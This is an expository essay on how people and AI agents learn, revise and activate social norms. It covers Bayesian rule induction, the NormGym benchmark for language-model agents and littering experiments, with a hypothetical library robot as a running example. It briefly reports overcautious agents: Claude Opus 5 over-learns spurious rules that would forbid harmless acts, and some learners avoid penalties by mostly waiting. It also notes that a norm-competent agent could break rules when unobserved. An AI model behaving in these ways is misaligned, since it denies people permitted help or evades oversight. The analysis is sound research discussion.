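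Some of the better evidence for this view is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was "not allowed". In another, adults learned about an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. Their idea of a normal stagnar combined the lengths they had seen with information about which lengths were good for hunting. Heyes argues that a mechanism dedicated to prescriptions should not be so influenced by how common something is. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because a dedicated mechanism might sensibly use frequency as a clue when people seldom state their norms aloud. Designers have reason to be careful, because an agent that learned this way could easily mistake what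 is common for what is required, and conclude that everyone at the beach *ought* to eat ice cream because many people do.

Westra and Andrews question whether there is one process to find at all. They start from what they call a normative regularity, a pattern of conformity that members of a community maintain through their responses to one another, and ask what sustains each one. The answers vary a great deal:

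- Travellers learn local tipping customs from a guidebook and remember them as explicit statements.
- A newcomer to an escalator who stands still gets jostled by people walking past, and learns to walk without ever thinking of a rule.
- Skiers stay on the marked runs because the runs lead to the lifts and the car park. Ski patrols scold the few who leave them, but most skiers would conform without having heard of the ban.

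In the last case, the knowledge of the norm may be entirely in the design of the hill. Malle and colleagues would not say that such a skier complies with a norm, because he or she isn't responding to what others do and demand. Westra and Andrews accept a broader category and acknowledge that it includes the marching swarms of Mormon crickets, in which each insect keeps moving to avoid being eaten by the one behind.

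Several kinds of evidence could help separate these positions. Heyes proposes variations on an experiment in which a young child watches an adult move an object and then protests when a puppet moves it differently. If the child is reacting to something unfamiliar, protests should become rarer as the puppet's movement becomes familiar, and even reverse if the experimenter has previously rewarded the child for doing the opposite of what adults do. If the child has inferred a rule and is enforcing it, neither change should make much difference.

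A second test is whether normative reasoning varies with what children hear. In one study of 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of their conversations with parents and peers predicted how their moral reasoning developed. That fits cultural inheritance, but parents also pass on genes, so a training experiment would be more convincing. A norm-related ability that appeared before children could have learned it would instead support Sripada and Stich's account.

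Westra and Andrews call their own view strong pluralism. They distinguish it from a weak form, in which the many processes make up one integrated system with a common evolutionary function. The weak form should yield specific predictions about how the parts exchange information. They concede that the strong form makes very few general predictions, so researchers would have to test it one norm at a time.

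Language models pick up many human norms without a built-in norm mechanism, which suggests that general learning can be enough to acquire them. But the models train on far more language than any child hears, and much of it states norms outright, so their success doesn't settle how children learn norms.

### Completing the pattern

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models people as if their brains contained something like a language model. On this theory, people act by completing a pattern. They work out what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, then ask what "a person such as I" would do "in a situation such as this".

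The formal version represents a decision as a growing sequence of pieces of text, called the global workspace:

(o, z₁, z₂, …, z_K, a)

Here o is what the agent observes, a is the action it ends up taking, and each z between them is a thought, goal or memory. A new piece can come from a network p that continues a prompt:

zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁))

The function φₖ turns the workspace so far into a prompt, perhaps by adding "What kind of situation is this?" The symbol ~ means that the new text is a random draw from the continuations that the network considers possible, with likelier ones drawn more often. A new piece can also come from the agent's memory M:

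zₖ = the m in M with the highest S(m, φ_Q(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁))

In this case, φ_Q turns the workspace into a query, S measures similarity, and the agent retrieves the closest match, much as an exemplar store would. To choose an action, the agent gives the network a final prompt, such as "What does Alice do next?" It then adds the whole episode to its memory, and none of these steps involves a reward.

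In the researchers' example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She retrieves the memories that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also retrieves "It is forbidden to eat apples", that completion becomes less likely. If she sees a plate instead of the banana, she needs no memory to stop her from eating the plate, because the network's weights already make that very unlikely.

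Leibo and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish two kinds of norm. People can state an explicit norm in words. A newly learned explicit norm is stored in memory and affects behaviour only when the agent retrieves it into the workspace. An implicit norm is part of the network's weights, the model's counterpart of long-term memory in the cortex. For example, people notice when someone stands too close or too far away in conversation, but struggle to state the rule. With repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit. For the library robot, a notice that the reading room closes early on Friday would be explicit, while its sense of how loudly to speak might be implicit.

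The theory sets out to explain five facts about norms:

1. **They depend on context.** Everything the agent notices about the situation and its own role is in the workspace, so all of it can affect the completion.
2. **Their content is often arbitrary.** Agents reproduce precedents, such as shaking hands, whether or not the precedents are useful.
3. **Following them is usually automatic.** A familiar situation needs only a short completion. Deliberation needs a long chain of them, which a distracting task can interrupt.
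4. **They can change quickly.** Each person who adopts a new practice supplies a precedent for others. In one experiment, once a minority of about 25% held to a new convention, the whole group adopted it.
5. **People sanction violations.** The theory defines normative behaviour as behaviour that a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages.

Some of these explanations are stronger than others. The first three follow fairly directly from how the model works. Many other theories also predict rapid change, because they include feedback between people. The fifth is true by definition, as Leibo and colleagues more or less acknowledge.

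They mainly criticise the idea that people maximise a reward that the modeller fixes in advance. They object that such models depend on numbers the modeller has little basis for choosing. The library robot stayed silent when a certain sanction carried a penalty of 8 points, but it would talk if the penalty were 4, and the designer cannot tell from the library which figure is correct.

Fixed rewards also fit badly with changing tastes. If someone prefers rock music one year and electronic music the next, a method that infers one unchanging reward from both choices will get their preferences wrong. Another difficulty is that sanctions teach people who aren't their targets. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister never hears the remark and so isn't punished, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. In the theory, a sanction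 is information that makes an act a less likely completion, so it affects bystanders too.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion can reproduce the same effects, since an agent whose workspace contains the goal of maximising profit will complete the pattern with profitable actions. On this view, weighing consequences is another learned practice, which economists, for example, expect of one another. They conclude that their theory is simpler because it needs one mechanism, while the rival theory needs both a drive to maximise and a specification of what to maximise.

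A reward-based theorist's strongest reply is that this comparison leaves out how the network acquired its weights. A large language model's weights are billions of learned numbers that summarise much of a culture, which is a lot to assume to remove a few rewards. The theory starts from adults who already have their culture and, by design, includes little about how children acquire it, which is where the evidence for reward is strongest. Heyes cites studies in which learning that other people agreed with one's judgment activated the brain's reward system, and another in which learning what a group preferred depended on the same dopamine mechanisms as learning which of two boxes earned points. Heyes also cites a 2009 brain study by Klucharev and colleagues as evidence of reward, while Leibo and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that norm violations stand out to the brain.

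Language models provide grounds for a similar objection. Leibo and colleagues compare implicit norms to the results of training methods that change a model's weights. One method they cite, from Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, trains the model to earn a reward based on people's rankings of its answers. A defender could say that reward shapes the network, which then runs by pattern completion. That seems sensible, but it means giving up the claim that a theory of norms can do without reward. The theory explains how an agent with a culture chooses what to do more convincingly than it explains how the agent came to have that culture.

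### Inspecting and correcting such agents

Suppose the library robot has whispered in the reading room, and a librarian wants to know why and to stop it from happening again. With written rules, she could look up the relevant entry and change it. With exemplars, she could see which cases the robot consulted and add a new one, in which a robot whispers an answer in the reading room and the verdict is "wrong". The new case matches the act exactly, so it adds 1 to the "wrong" side, which now wins by 1.75 to 0.75 when the robot consults every case. But it also has a similarity of 0.5 to whispering a warning there, so it would count against that too.

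*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares AI models that apply general values directly with models that first consult chosen precedents to see how those values apply. Using precedents is meant to make the results more predictable, because the people who select the cases know what meaning they have given to words such as "fair". This is a reason to expect predictability rather than a measurement of it, and it assumes that the system consistently retrieves the right cases.

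If the robot has learned its norms as habits, the librarian has no entry or case to read. She can only test the robot in many situations and correct it through further experience. The correction may not last because, as Heyes notes, the implicit processes have nothing like a norm database to protect norms from later change. A robot that keeps learning at work could start whispering again if visitors smile when it does.

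For an agent that completes patterns, the remedy depends on where the norm is stored. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention by imagining that some fraction of the remembered instances of one act are replaced with instances of another. An assessor could make this edit to a machine's memory. If the robot still whispers after the assessor changes every relevant memory to show robots using their screens, the habit is probably in its weights. Adding an instruction to its memory may then do little, since Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms to prevail over explicit ones. Retraining is likely to be more robust, but it is slower and may alter other behaviour the librarian wanted to keep.

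She could also ask the robot for its reasons, but its answer would be another completion. Leibo and colleagues point to patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When the half without speech prompts an action, the speaking half confidently invents a reason for it. A fluent explanation from the robot could be wrong in the same way. The judge in *Workerville* is slightly easier to check, because an inspector can see which three cases the model received, though not how much each one affected the verdict.

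## Learning which norms are in force

A norm store is useful only if it holds the norms of the community the robot is in. Suppose the library robot moves to a new branch with a large entrance hall. It can represent a rule against phone calls in the hall, but it doesn't know whether this branch has one. No notice mentions phones, and libraries have different rules about them.

### Kinds of evidence

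Malle and colleagues divide the evidence for norms into four kinds, and add that a robot could question people directly, as travellers question locals:

- Instruction is the most direct. The wording of a notice can also reveal how strongly people insist on the rule. But signs are rare, people seldom state norms aloud, and an instruction never spells out its context completely.
- Other people's behaviour reveals what is common. Uniformity is a further clue. People queue for ice cream in much the same way but eat it in many different ways, which suggests that only the queue follows a norm.
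- The consequences of behaviour help to separate norms from desires. Everyone would rather go straight to the front of the queue, so those who wait are giving something up, and a norm would explain why. Behaviour that benefits other people, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm.
- Disapproval reveals a prohibition both to the offender and to anyone watching, and a stronger reaction suggests a stronger demand. Praise is less useful, because people seldom praise one another for merely doing what a norm requires.
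- Questions can cover acts that nobody has performed in front of the robot.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried the last method on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it through ten places on a university campus, including libraries, kitchens and bathrooms. In each, Pepper asked a person up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk loudly or walk around. The first answer set the interval for that permission to [1, 1] or [0, 0], and later answers could change it. For a library, Pepper ended with [0, 0] for talking loudly, [0, 0.5] for talking quietly and no entry for walking.

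Asking questions is quick, but an interval of [1, 1] after one answer means that the robot is completely certain because of what one person said. Ayub and Wagner set the limit of three questions because people would find more annoying. A robot should therefore save its questions for norms it can't easily learn by watching, many of which are prohibitions.

### Why prohibitions are hard to observe

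A robot can see people comply with a prescription because they do something, but compliance with a prohibition usually leaves nothing to observe. In an hour, the robot might watch forty visitors cross the hall without making a call. None of them juggles or commits murder either, and the robot can't tell from their behaviour which of these acts are forbidden and which ones nobody felt like doing.

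Seeing someone violate a norm would help a robot learn it, because somebody might object. But Malle and colleagues point out that people express disapproval less often in communities where most people comply, and those are the communities where one would want a robot to learn. A robot in a library could break possible rules to see whether anyone complains, but few libraries would allow this.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose letting a robot make its mistakes about norms in a game. The designers first survey the community to give the robot a starting set of norms. The robot then proposes plans for a task, in text or in virtual reality, and people from the community correct them. If it proposes a forbidden act, it can learn from the correction without doing any harm. Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested the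 method when they described it.

Prescriptions cause a different problem for a robot that learns from sanctions, because the sanction is for something that wasn't done. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) simulates a restaurant where a waiter may yell at a customer who leaves no tip. An onlooker that doesn't know the norm sees the customer arrive, order, eat, pay and get shouted at. It has to search its records of other visits to find the missing step.

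### Bayesian rule induction

A robot needs some way to combine these scraps of evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, start with a list of candidate rules and give each one a prior probability of being in force. After each observation e, the agent revises the probability of a norm N by Bayes' theorem:

P(N | e) = P(e | N) P(N) / [P(e | N) P(N) + P(e | not N) P(not N)]

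Let N be "no phone calls in the hall", with a prior of 0.2. The robot sees a visitor make a call and a librarian tell him off. Suppose that a caller has a 0.7 chance of a sanction if the norm holds, and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't, since people sometimes scold others for unrelated reasons. The probability of the norm becomes

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.18 ≈ 0.78

Suppose instead that the robot sees one visitor cross the hall without making a call. If the chance of this is 0.95 when the norm is in force and 0.7 when it isn't, the probability that the norm is in force rises only from 0.2 to about 0.25. It takes roughly nine such visitors to match the effect of one sanction, and ten raise the probability to about 0.84.

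Even this result depends on the assumption that three visitors in ten would make a call if they were free to. If only six in a hundred would, the chance that a visitor makes no call without the norm is 0.94, and ten quiet visitors raise the probability that the norm is in force only to 0.22. The calculation also treats the visitors as independent. If the hall has no phone signal, all ten will stay off their phones whether or not the norm is in force, and the robot will still become confident that it is.

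Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan derive such probabilities by modeling how other agents plan. The chance that an agent takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward it can expect after that action, and breaking a norm lowers Q. Suppose staying off the phone is worth 0.85 points more to a visitor than calling. Since exp(0.85) is about 2.3, the visitor is 2.3 times as likely to stay off the phone as to call, which gives the probability of 0.7. If a norm lowers the value of calling by 2.1 points, the ratio rises to about 19 and the probability to 0.95.

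This method can therefore learn from what people give up to follow a norm. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm could use that information. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can, but they operate in a simulation where a learner can calculate what everyone would gain. A library robot would have to guess how much each visitor wants to make a phone call.

Two simplifications keep the calculation manageable. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and shares them, so it doesn't have to infer what each agent believes. It also assesses each rule as if it were the only one, because 68 candidate rules have about 3 × 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to check.

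In the main experiment, agents gathered apples beside a river that slowly became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five of the 68 rules, including a duty for cleaners to clean the river, and a newcomer watched them for 300 steps. It became confident of most of the five, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But its average confidence in a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner reached only 0.4. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase the cleaner, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

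It also learned far too many rules. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For instance, it inferred that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty. The others had never moved when the river was that dirty, but only because they cleaned it sooner. The second simplification made this worse, because a learner that assesses each rule separately can't detect that one rule already explains the evidence for another.

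These agents never sanctioned one another. An earlier method, which Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, published in 2016, learns from both compliance and sanctions. It builds the chance of a sanction from three numbers: the chance p that someone notices a violation, the chance q that a person who notices it objects, and the chance u of a punishment unrelated to any norm. A violation then draws a sanction with probability

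u + (1 − u) × p × q

With u = 0.05, p = 0.9 and q = 0.76, this comes to the 0.7 in the phone example.

Their method also shows that the example is incomplete, because it counted only the librarian's reaction. The call is evidence against the norm, since a visitor has a 0.05 chance of calling if the norm holds and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. A robot that watches everyone in the hall should count both the call and the reaction, which raises the probability from 0.2 to only 0.37. The example's higher figure is right for a robot that notices visitors only when they are on the phone.

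Cranefield and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with two others in a simulation where agents travelled between 35 points and broke the norms 1% of the time. After 20 observations, about 65% of the routes chosen by the Bayesian method complied with the true norms. A method that relied on sanctions scored 45%. One based on the assumption that nearly everyone complies scored 0%, because it inferred so many false rules that it treated permissible routes as violations. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the experimenters wrote the true norms in the same notation the method used for its candidate norms.

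### Normative competence and NormGym

Inferring a rule is part of normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to their cause and adjust. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this competence requires more than knowing a list of norms. No list can cover every situation, and norms change, so a competent agent must work out what a community expects now and how those expectations are likely to change. They distinguish normative competence from normative compliance, which means following the rules. An agent that is excellent at predicting sanctions could use that skill to break rules when nobody is looking.

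Li and colleagues designed *NormGym* to measure this competence in language-model agents. Other benchmarks test familiar norms that a task leaves unstated, whereas *NormGym* has 50 arbitrary ones in four families:

- Access norms (12) limit where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) limit how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
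- Coordination norms (16) fix the shape of the queue at a counter, which might have to zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) govern shared space. One of them assigns each social group its own seating area.

The newcomer spends its 200 learning steps in a café. One of the other agents ignores the norm so that the newcomer can observe violations, and a red X immediately marks every offender. The newcomer then faces six tests for each norm, three in the same café and three in a layout it has never seen, such as a bank or a pharmacy. In each test, it has to reach a target and then leave, and the shortest route breaks the norm. "Joint success" means that the agent completes the whole task without a violation.

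| Agent | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance (25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that it can nearly always follow a norm it knows, so most of its failures come from not having learned the norm. The small drop on new layouts suggests that the stronger models learned something about the rule itself as well as a safe route through the café.

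The human figure of 88% is based on the best performance for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms, so about four people attempted each one. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person may well do worse.

The models' written guesses improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but changed its mind only after it was penalised itself. With the figures from the phone example, four unpunished violations should reduce a confidence of 0.9 to about 0.08.

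The set-up may explain part of this asymmetry. According to Li and colleagues, the prompt text pointed out any sanction on the newcomer, and the model's memory recorded whether the newcomer had received one. The marks on other offenders appeared in the picture of the scene, where a model could more easily overlook them. Human participants saw the marks on a screen, and most said they relied either on watching others or equally on others' behaviour and their own mistakes.

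Claude Opus 5 also over-learned, often ending with four or more rules when only one was in force. Of the rules it stated, 43% were spurious additions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. An agent like this might break no norms and still be a nuisance, because it would refuse to do things nobody minds.

An agent can also avoid sanctions by doing very little. Li and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement learners on each norm for a million steps, with a penalty for violations twice the reward for reaching a goal. In the café tests, these learners waited on about 55% of their steps and achieved joint success at most 12.7% of the time. Without penalties, one of them completed every café task but achieved joint success only 6.7% of the time.

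Training a language model directly on the component skills helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it only to judge whether another agent's move broke a norm raised its accuracy at that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success stayed at 0%. Training it both to judge moves and to choose them raised joint success to 13.7%. Even then, the model hardly revised its guesses after watching others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for larger models.

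The paper also acknowledges that *NormGym* simplifies social life. Each norm stays fixed, every violation brings an immediate public sanction, and the other agents follow scripts. A real library would be harder for a robot in these respects, since a disapproving glare may come late or not at all, but the robot could ask a librarian about the rules.

### Revising a norm when practice changes

Suppose the library does have a rule against phone calls, and later drops it. Simple Bayesian updating can respond very slowly to the change, because the method described so far assumes that a norm is either always in force or never in force. After watching 500 visitors stay off their phones, the robot is almost certain of the norm. Once the rule is dropped, the robot would need to watch roughly 225 more visitors before its confidence fell to one half, even if three in ten of them made calls and hardly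 anyone objected.

A designer can fix this by allowing for change. If the robot assumes a 1% chance each night that the norm has lapsed, it starts the next morning with a confidence of at most 0.99, however much evidence it had before. After a real change, about seven visitors would then be enough. The drawback is that a run of unusual visitors will sometimes make the robot doubt a norm that is still in force.

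Savarimuthu and colleagues use a simpler method. Their agent checks its stored norms at regular intervals and deletes any for which it finds no evidence of sanctions. This would work for a tipping norm in a restaurant where some customers always forget to tip. But a norm that everyone obeys produces no sanctions, so the agent would delete some of the community's best-kept rules. It should check whether people are breaking the norm without anyone minding, because only that suggests the norm has lapsed.

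People can keep demanding that a norm be followed after many have stopped following it, so the robot also needs to update its estimates of demand and prevalence separately. If half the visitors now make calls but others still glare at them, the robot should lower its estimate of prevalence and keep its estimate of demand. If it only copied common behavior, it would start making noise while people still objected.

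An official announcement can change a norm much faster than changes in behaviour can. A legislature can make seat belts compulsory overnight. Hadfield and her co-authors use the term "classification institution" for a body or practice that settles which acts count as punishable, and they argue that a competent agent must also watch whether people still enforce the institution's decisions. A new notice allowing calls is strong evidence that the norm has changed, but the robot should still check whether the regular visitors accept it.

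Past behaviour may be a poor guide to how quickly a norm will change. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes slow change, as younger people with different views replace older ones, and sudden change, when many people already dislike a norm but stay silent because objecting seems too risky. Once objecting seems safer, the norm can collapse quickly. The robot would get no warning of this from watching a silent hall, but it might from asking people privately.

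However, the robot should not revise a norm for one determined visitor. Leibo and colleagues argue that a norm gets its force from the many people who apply it in a similar way, so only collective action can change it. Twenty calls by one person are therefore much weaker evidence than one call by each of twenty people. Weighing calls this way also gives some protection against people who try to corrupt the robot.

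A robot can also learn the wrong norms from other robots. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established norms, the learners tried out possible rules, took one another's behaviour as evidence of existing norms, and converged on a shared set of rules, many of them pointless. In another experiment, new agents repeatedly replaced old ones, and the group gradually forgot all of its original obligations. A library with several robots should therefore have them learn its norms from people and give little weight to what the other robots do.

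## Recognising the situation and activating the right norms

A robot can hold the right norms and still break them if it doesn't recognise the situation it is in. If the library robot doesn't register that it has entered the reading room, it won't activate its norm about quiet and may keep talking at full volume. People have to activate their norms too, and psychologists have studied for decades how they do it, often by counting how many people drop litter.

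### Litter and attention

Americans widely disapprove of littering, yet many of them litter. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) explain this by proposing that a norm guides people mainly while something in the situation makes them think of it. They distinguish what most people do from what most people approve of, which roughly matches the distinction between prevalence and demand. They expect people to follow whichever of the two has their attention.

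Their first experiment took place in a hospital's parking garage. The experimenters either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, and they put a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car. As 139 visitors returned to their cars, some saw a stranger drop a handbill, while others saw the stranger simply walk past. There were no bins, so each driver had to take the handbill away or drop it. These are the percentages who dropped it:

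| | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Stranger dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

The experimenters wanted the falling handbill to make people look at the floor. If visitors had just copied the stranger, littering would have risen on both floors, but it fell from 14% to 6% on the clean floor and rose from 32% to 54% on the littered one. Neither change was significant by itself, but the difference in littering between the two floors was significantly larger when the stranger littered.

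A larger experiment seemed to confirm this. In a women's dormitory, 484 residents found fliers in their mailboxes. When the floor was clean, 10.7% dropped the flier, and when it was littered, 26.7% did. When the floor was clean except for a piece of watermelon rind, only 3.6% did. Cialdini and colleagues thought the rind made people notice how clean everything else was.

*Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct as tested by Cialdini* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2021) failed to replicate the watermelon effect in two preregistered field experiments and one online experiment, with 1,798 participants in all. People again littered less in clean places than in littered ones, but a single piece of litter led to as much littering as a floor covered in it. However, a follow-up experiment found that the single piece made the norm against littering more salient. Bringing a norm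 to mind may therefore not be enough to make people follow it.

This failure matters because the difference in littering between clean and littered places, though sometimes large, is weak evidence that the setting activates a norm. *Are Academics Messy?* (2009) found that 59% of people littered in a university common room when it was messy and 18% when it was clean. *Clean environments as a social norm*, by Sagebiel, Karok and colleagues, found only a small effect for cigarette butts around campus benches. People may litter more in littered places simply because they think one more piece does little harm there, and the test with a single piece of litter could have ruled out this explanation.

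The experiments on disapproval offer better evidence. When wind blew the litter in the garage into a neat line against a wall, hardly anyone added to it. The researchers guessed that visitors thought somebody had swept it there. To test this, they left the litter scattered for some of 127 new visitors and swept it into three piles for the others. When a stranger dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered among scattered litter and 18% among the piles. When the stranger only walked past, the figures were 33% and 29%. The piles showed that somebody minded about litter, but they made little difference unless the dropped handbill drew attention to them.

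In another experiment, drivers outside a public library found a handbill on their windscreens with one of five messages. When the handbill asked them not to litter, 10% of drivers dropped it. The figure was 15% for a message about recycling, 18% for one about turning off lights, 22% for one about voting and 25% for one about visiting an art museum, which mentioned no norm. Students had earlier rated recycling as the closest of these norms to not littering and voting as the furthest. The pattern suggests that activating one norm partly activates related norms, as it would in a norm network. The overall trend was significant, but the only two messages that differed significantly from each other were those about littering and the art museum.

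In later work by the same group, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) reported in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* three experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when the experimenters had focused them on it. According to *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, focusing people on disapproval reduced littering even after they had moved to a different place, whereas focusing them on what others do had a much narrower effect. A designer might therefore let cues about what others demand activate a norm more readily than cues about what others do, but should also decide when the norm switches off.

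### Expecting to visit a library

Places may activate norms without anybody thinking about the rule. Aarts and Dijksterhuis tested this in *The Silence of the Library* (2003) by showing 50 students a picture of either an empty railway platform or the inside of a library for 30 seconds. They told everyone in the platform group, and some of the library group, that they would visit the place afterwards. The students then had to decide as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words.

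Students who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "whisper" and "quiet" in 524 milliseconds on average. Those who had only studied the library picture took 568 milliseconds, and those who expected to visit the station took 578. The three groups were about equally fast on words unrelated to silence.

A second experiment measured how loudly 69 students read ten words aloud. Those who expected to visit the library averaged 83.2 decibels, against 84.6 for those who had only studied the picture and 84.5 for the station group. A listener would barely notice a difference of 1.4 decibels, but any difference is striking, since the students were in a laboratory cubicle and nobody had asked them to be quiet.

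In a third experiment, students who expected to visit an expensive restaurant brushed biscuit crumbs off a table 1.8 times on average, three times as often as students who expected to visit a station. The effect was stronger in students who had been quicker, a month earlier, to say that good manners belong in such a restaurant. The number of recent visits to such restaurants made no detectable difference, so people may not need much practice in a place for its norms to become automatic.

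If these results are right, people activate a place's norms only when they recognise the place and it matters to what they are about to do. That would be a sensible design for a robot, which shouldn't lower its voice in a car park just because it can see a library.

The evidence is thin, though. The samples were small and most of the key results only modestly significant. The same laboratory extended the work in Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, but there seems to be no direct replication by an independent group. Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg (2008), in *Silence and Table Manners*, reported similar effects. It is safer not to count that paper as support, because the discovery of massive fraud by Stapel followed in 2011, as Bhaskaran recounts in *Can thinking of a professor really make you smarter?*

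Dijksterhuis reported in 1998 a related effect, that thinking about a professor improves people's test scores. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* describes nine experiments that failed to reproduce this. These failures are a reason to trust the library experiments less, but they don't refute them, because the professor effect needs a longer chain of associations than the library effect does.

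### Consequences and responsibility

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a different account of activation in the 1970s, mainly to explain when people help others. His norm activation model concerns personal norms, meaning a person's own sense that they ought to do something. One person can hold a personal norm without any community demanding it, so it needn't be a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense.

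In Schwartz's model, a personal norm becomes active when two conditions are met. The person must be aware that acting or failing to act has consequences for somebody else, and must feel responsible for them. Suppose a library visitor sees a shelf leaning over someone else. If she doesn't realise it could fall, her norm of warning people stays inactive. It may also stay inactive if she sees the danger but assumes the librarian at the next table will deal with it. People can escape an uncomfortable obligation by denying either condition, for example by telling themselves that the shelf has always leaned like that.

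The model might also explain some of the littering, since someone who thinks one more handbill does no harm isn't aware of any consequences. Designers have tried to use the model. *Persuasive Trash Cans* (de Kort, McCalley and Midden, 2008) tested whether a bin's design could activate norms against littering, including personal ones. In a study where people judged a litterer in a written scenario, activating a norm explicitly worked better than hinting at it.

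A robot can know that it is in a library without knowing whether a given task is its own, which is why the condition about responsibility matters. If two robots see the leaning shelf and each leaves the warning to the other, nobody warns the visitor. A designer could make the nearest robot responsible, or have every robot give the warning unless it has already heard one.

### Context first or features first

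Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, explored two models of how people or robots could activate the right norms for a context. A later paper by Malle and colleagues describes both. In the first, the agent gathers features until it is fairly sure what kind of context it is in, then loads the norms for that context. In the second, individual features can each activate norms directly, so the agent never has to identify the context.

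A library café shows how these two routes differ. The robot sees bookshelves and coffee cups, and its designer has given it only two contexts, "library" and "café", which it considers equally likely to begin with. The designer has also estimated how often each feature appears in each context:

| Feature | Chance in a library | Chance in a café |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshelves | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coffee cups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

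If the features are independent within each context, Bayes' theorem gives

P(library | shelves, cups) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

A context-first robot concludes that it is in a library and loads the library norms. It keeps its voice down and answers customers on its screen. It may remind people at the tables to stop talking. It never loads the norms about clearing used cups and not blocking the queue, because they belong to cafés.

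A feature-first robot does better here. The shelves activate "be quiet" and "put books back", the cups activate "clear away used cups", and the line at the counter activates "don't cut in". All of these norms suit the room, except perhaps "be quiet". If the robot also has to call out orders, that norm conflicts with "be quiet", but both are active, so the robot can compare them.

The context-first result is also fragile, because a small error in one estimate can change the robot's whole set of norms. If cups appeared in 10% of libraries rather than 20%, the two contexts would tie at 0.5. Correlated features can make the robot overconfident. If it counts two bookshelves as independent evidence, its confidence in "library" rises from 0.67 to about 0.95, even though a library or furnished café with one bookshelf often has several.

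The designer could add "library café" as a third context in which shelves and cups each appear 90% of the time. If all three contexts are equally likely beforehand, the robot gives the new one a probability of 0.75 and loads the right norms. But library cafés are rare. If the robot starts by assuming that one is only a tenth as likely as an ordinary library or café, the probability falls to 0.23 and "library" is again the most likely context. The designer also has to write a list of norms for every such combination.

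Feature-first activation avoids these lists, but Malle and colleagues note that it relies on the right features occurring together in the world. A robot whose rule about quiet depends only on bookshelves would also whisper in a furniture shop that sells them. The designer could add reading desks and the absence of price tags as conditions, but each added condition brings the rule closer to recognising a library.

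The human experiments don't show which route people take. A picture of a library contains dozens of features, any of which might have made the students quieter. The swept piles seem more like a case of a single feature activating a single norm, but the visitors may also have judged that they were in a well-kept garage.

Using both the scene and individual cues to activate norms seems sensible for a robot. Prescriptions tend to be specific to one scene, so the robot can load them together when it recognises that scene. A warning about danger applies anywhere, so a leaning shelf should activate it whatever kind of room the robot believes it is in.

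### Reducing the number of checks

Activation also keeps planning manageable. Suppose the robot has 500 norms, can choose from ten actions at each step, and plans six steps ahead. It then has a million possible plans containing six million steps in total, and checking every step against every norm takes three billion comparisons. If only ten norms are active, it takes 60 million. A more efficient planner could avoid many of these comparisons, but each extra step still multiplies the number of possible plans by ten.

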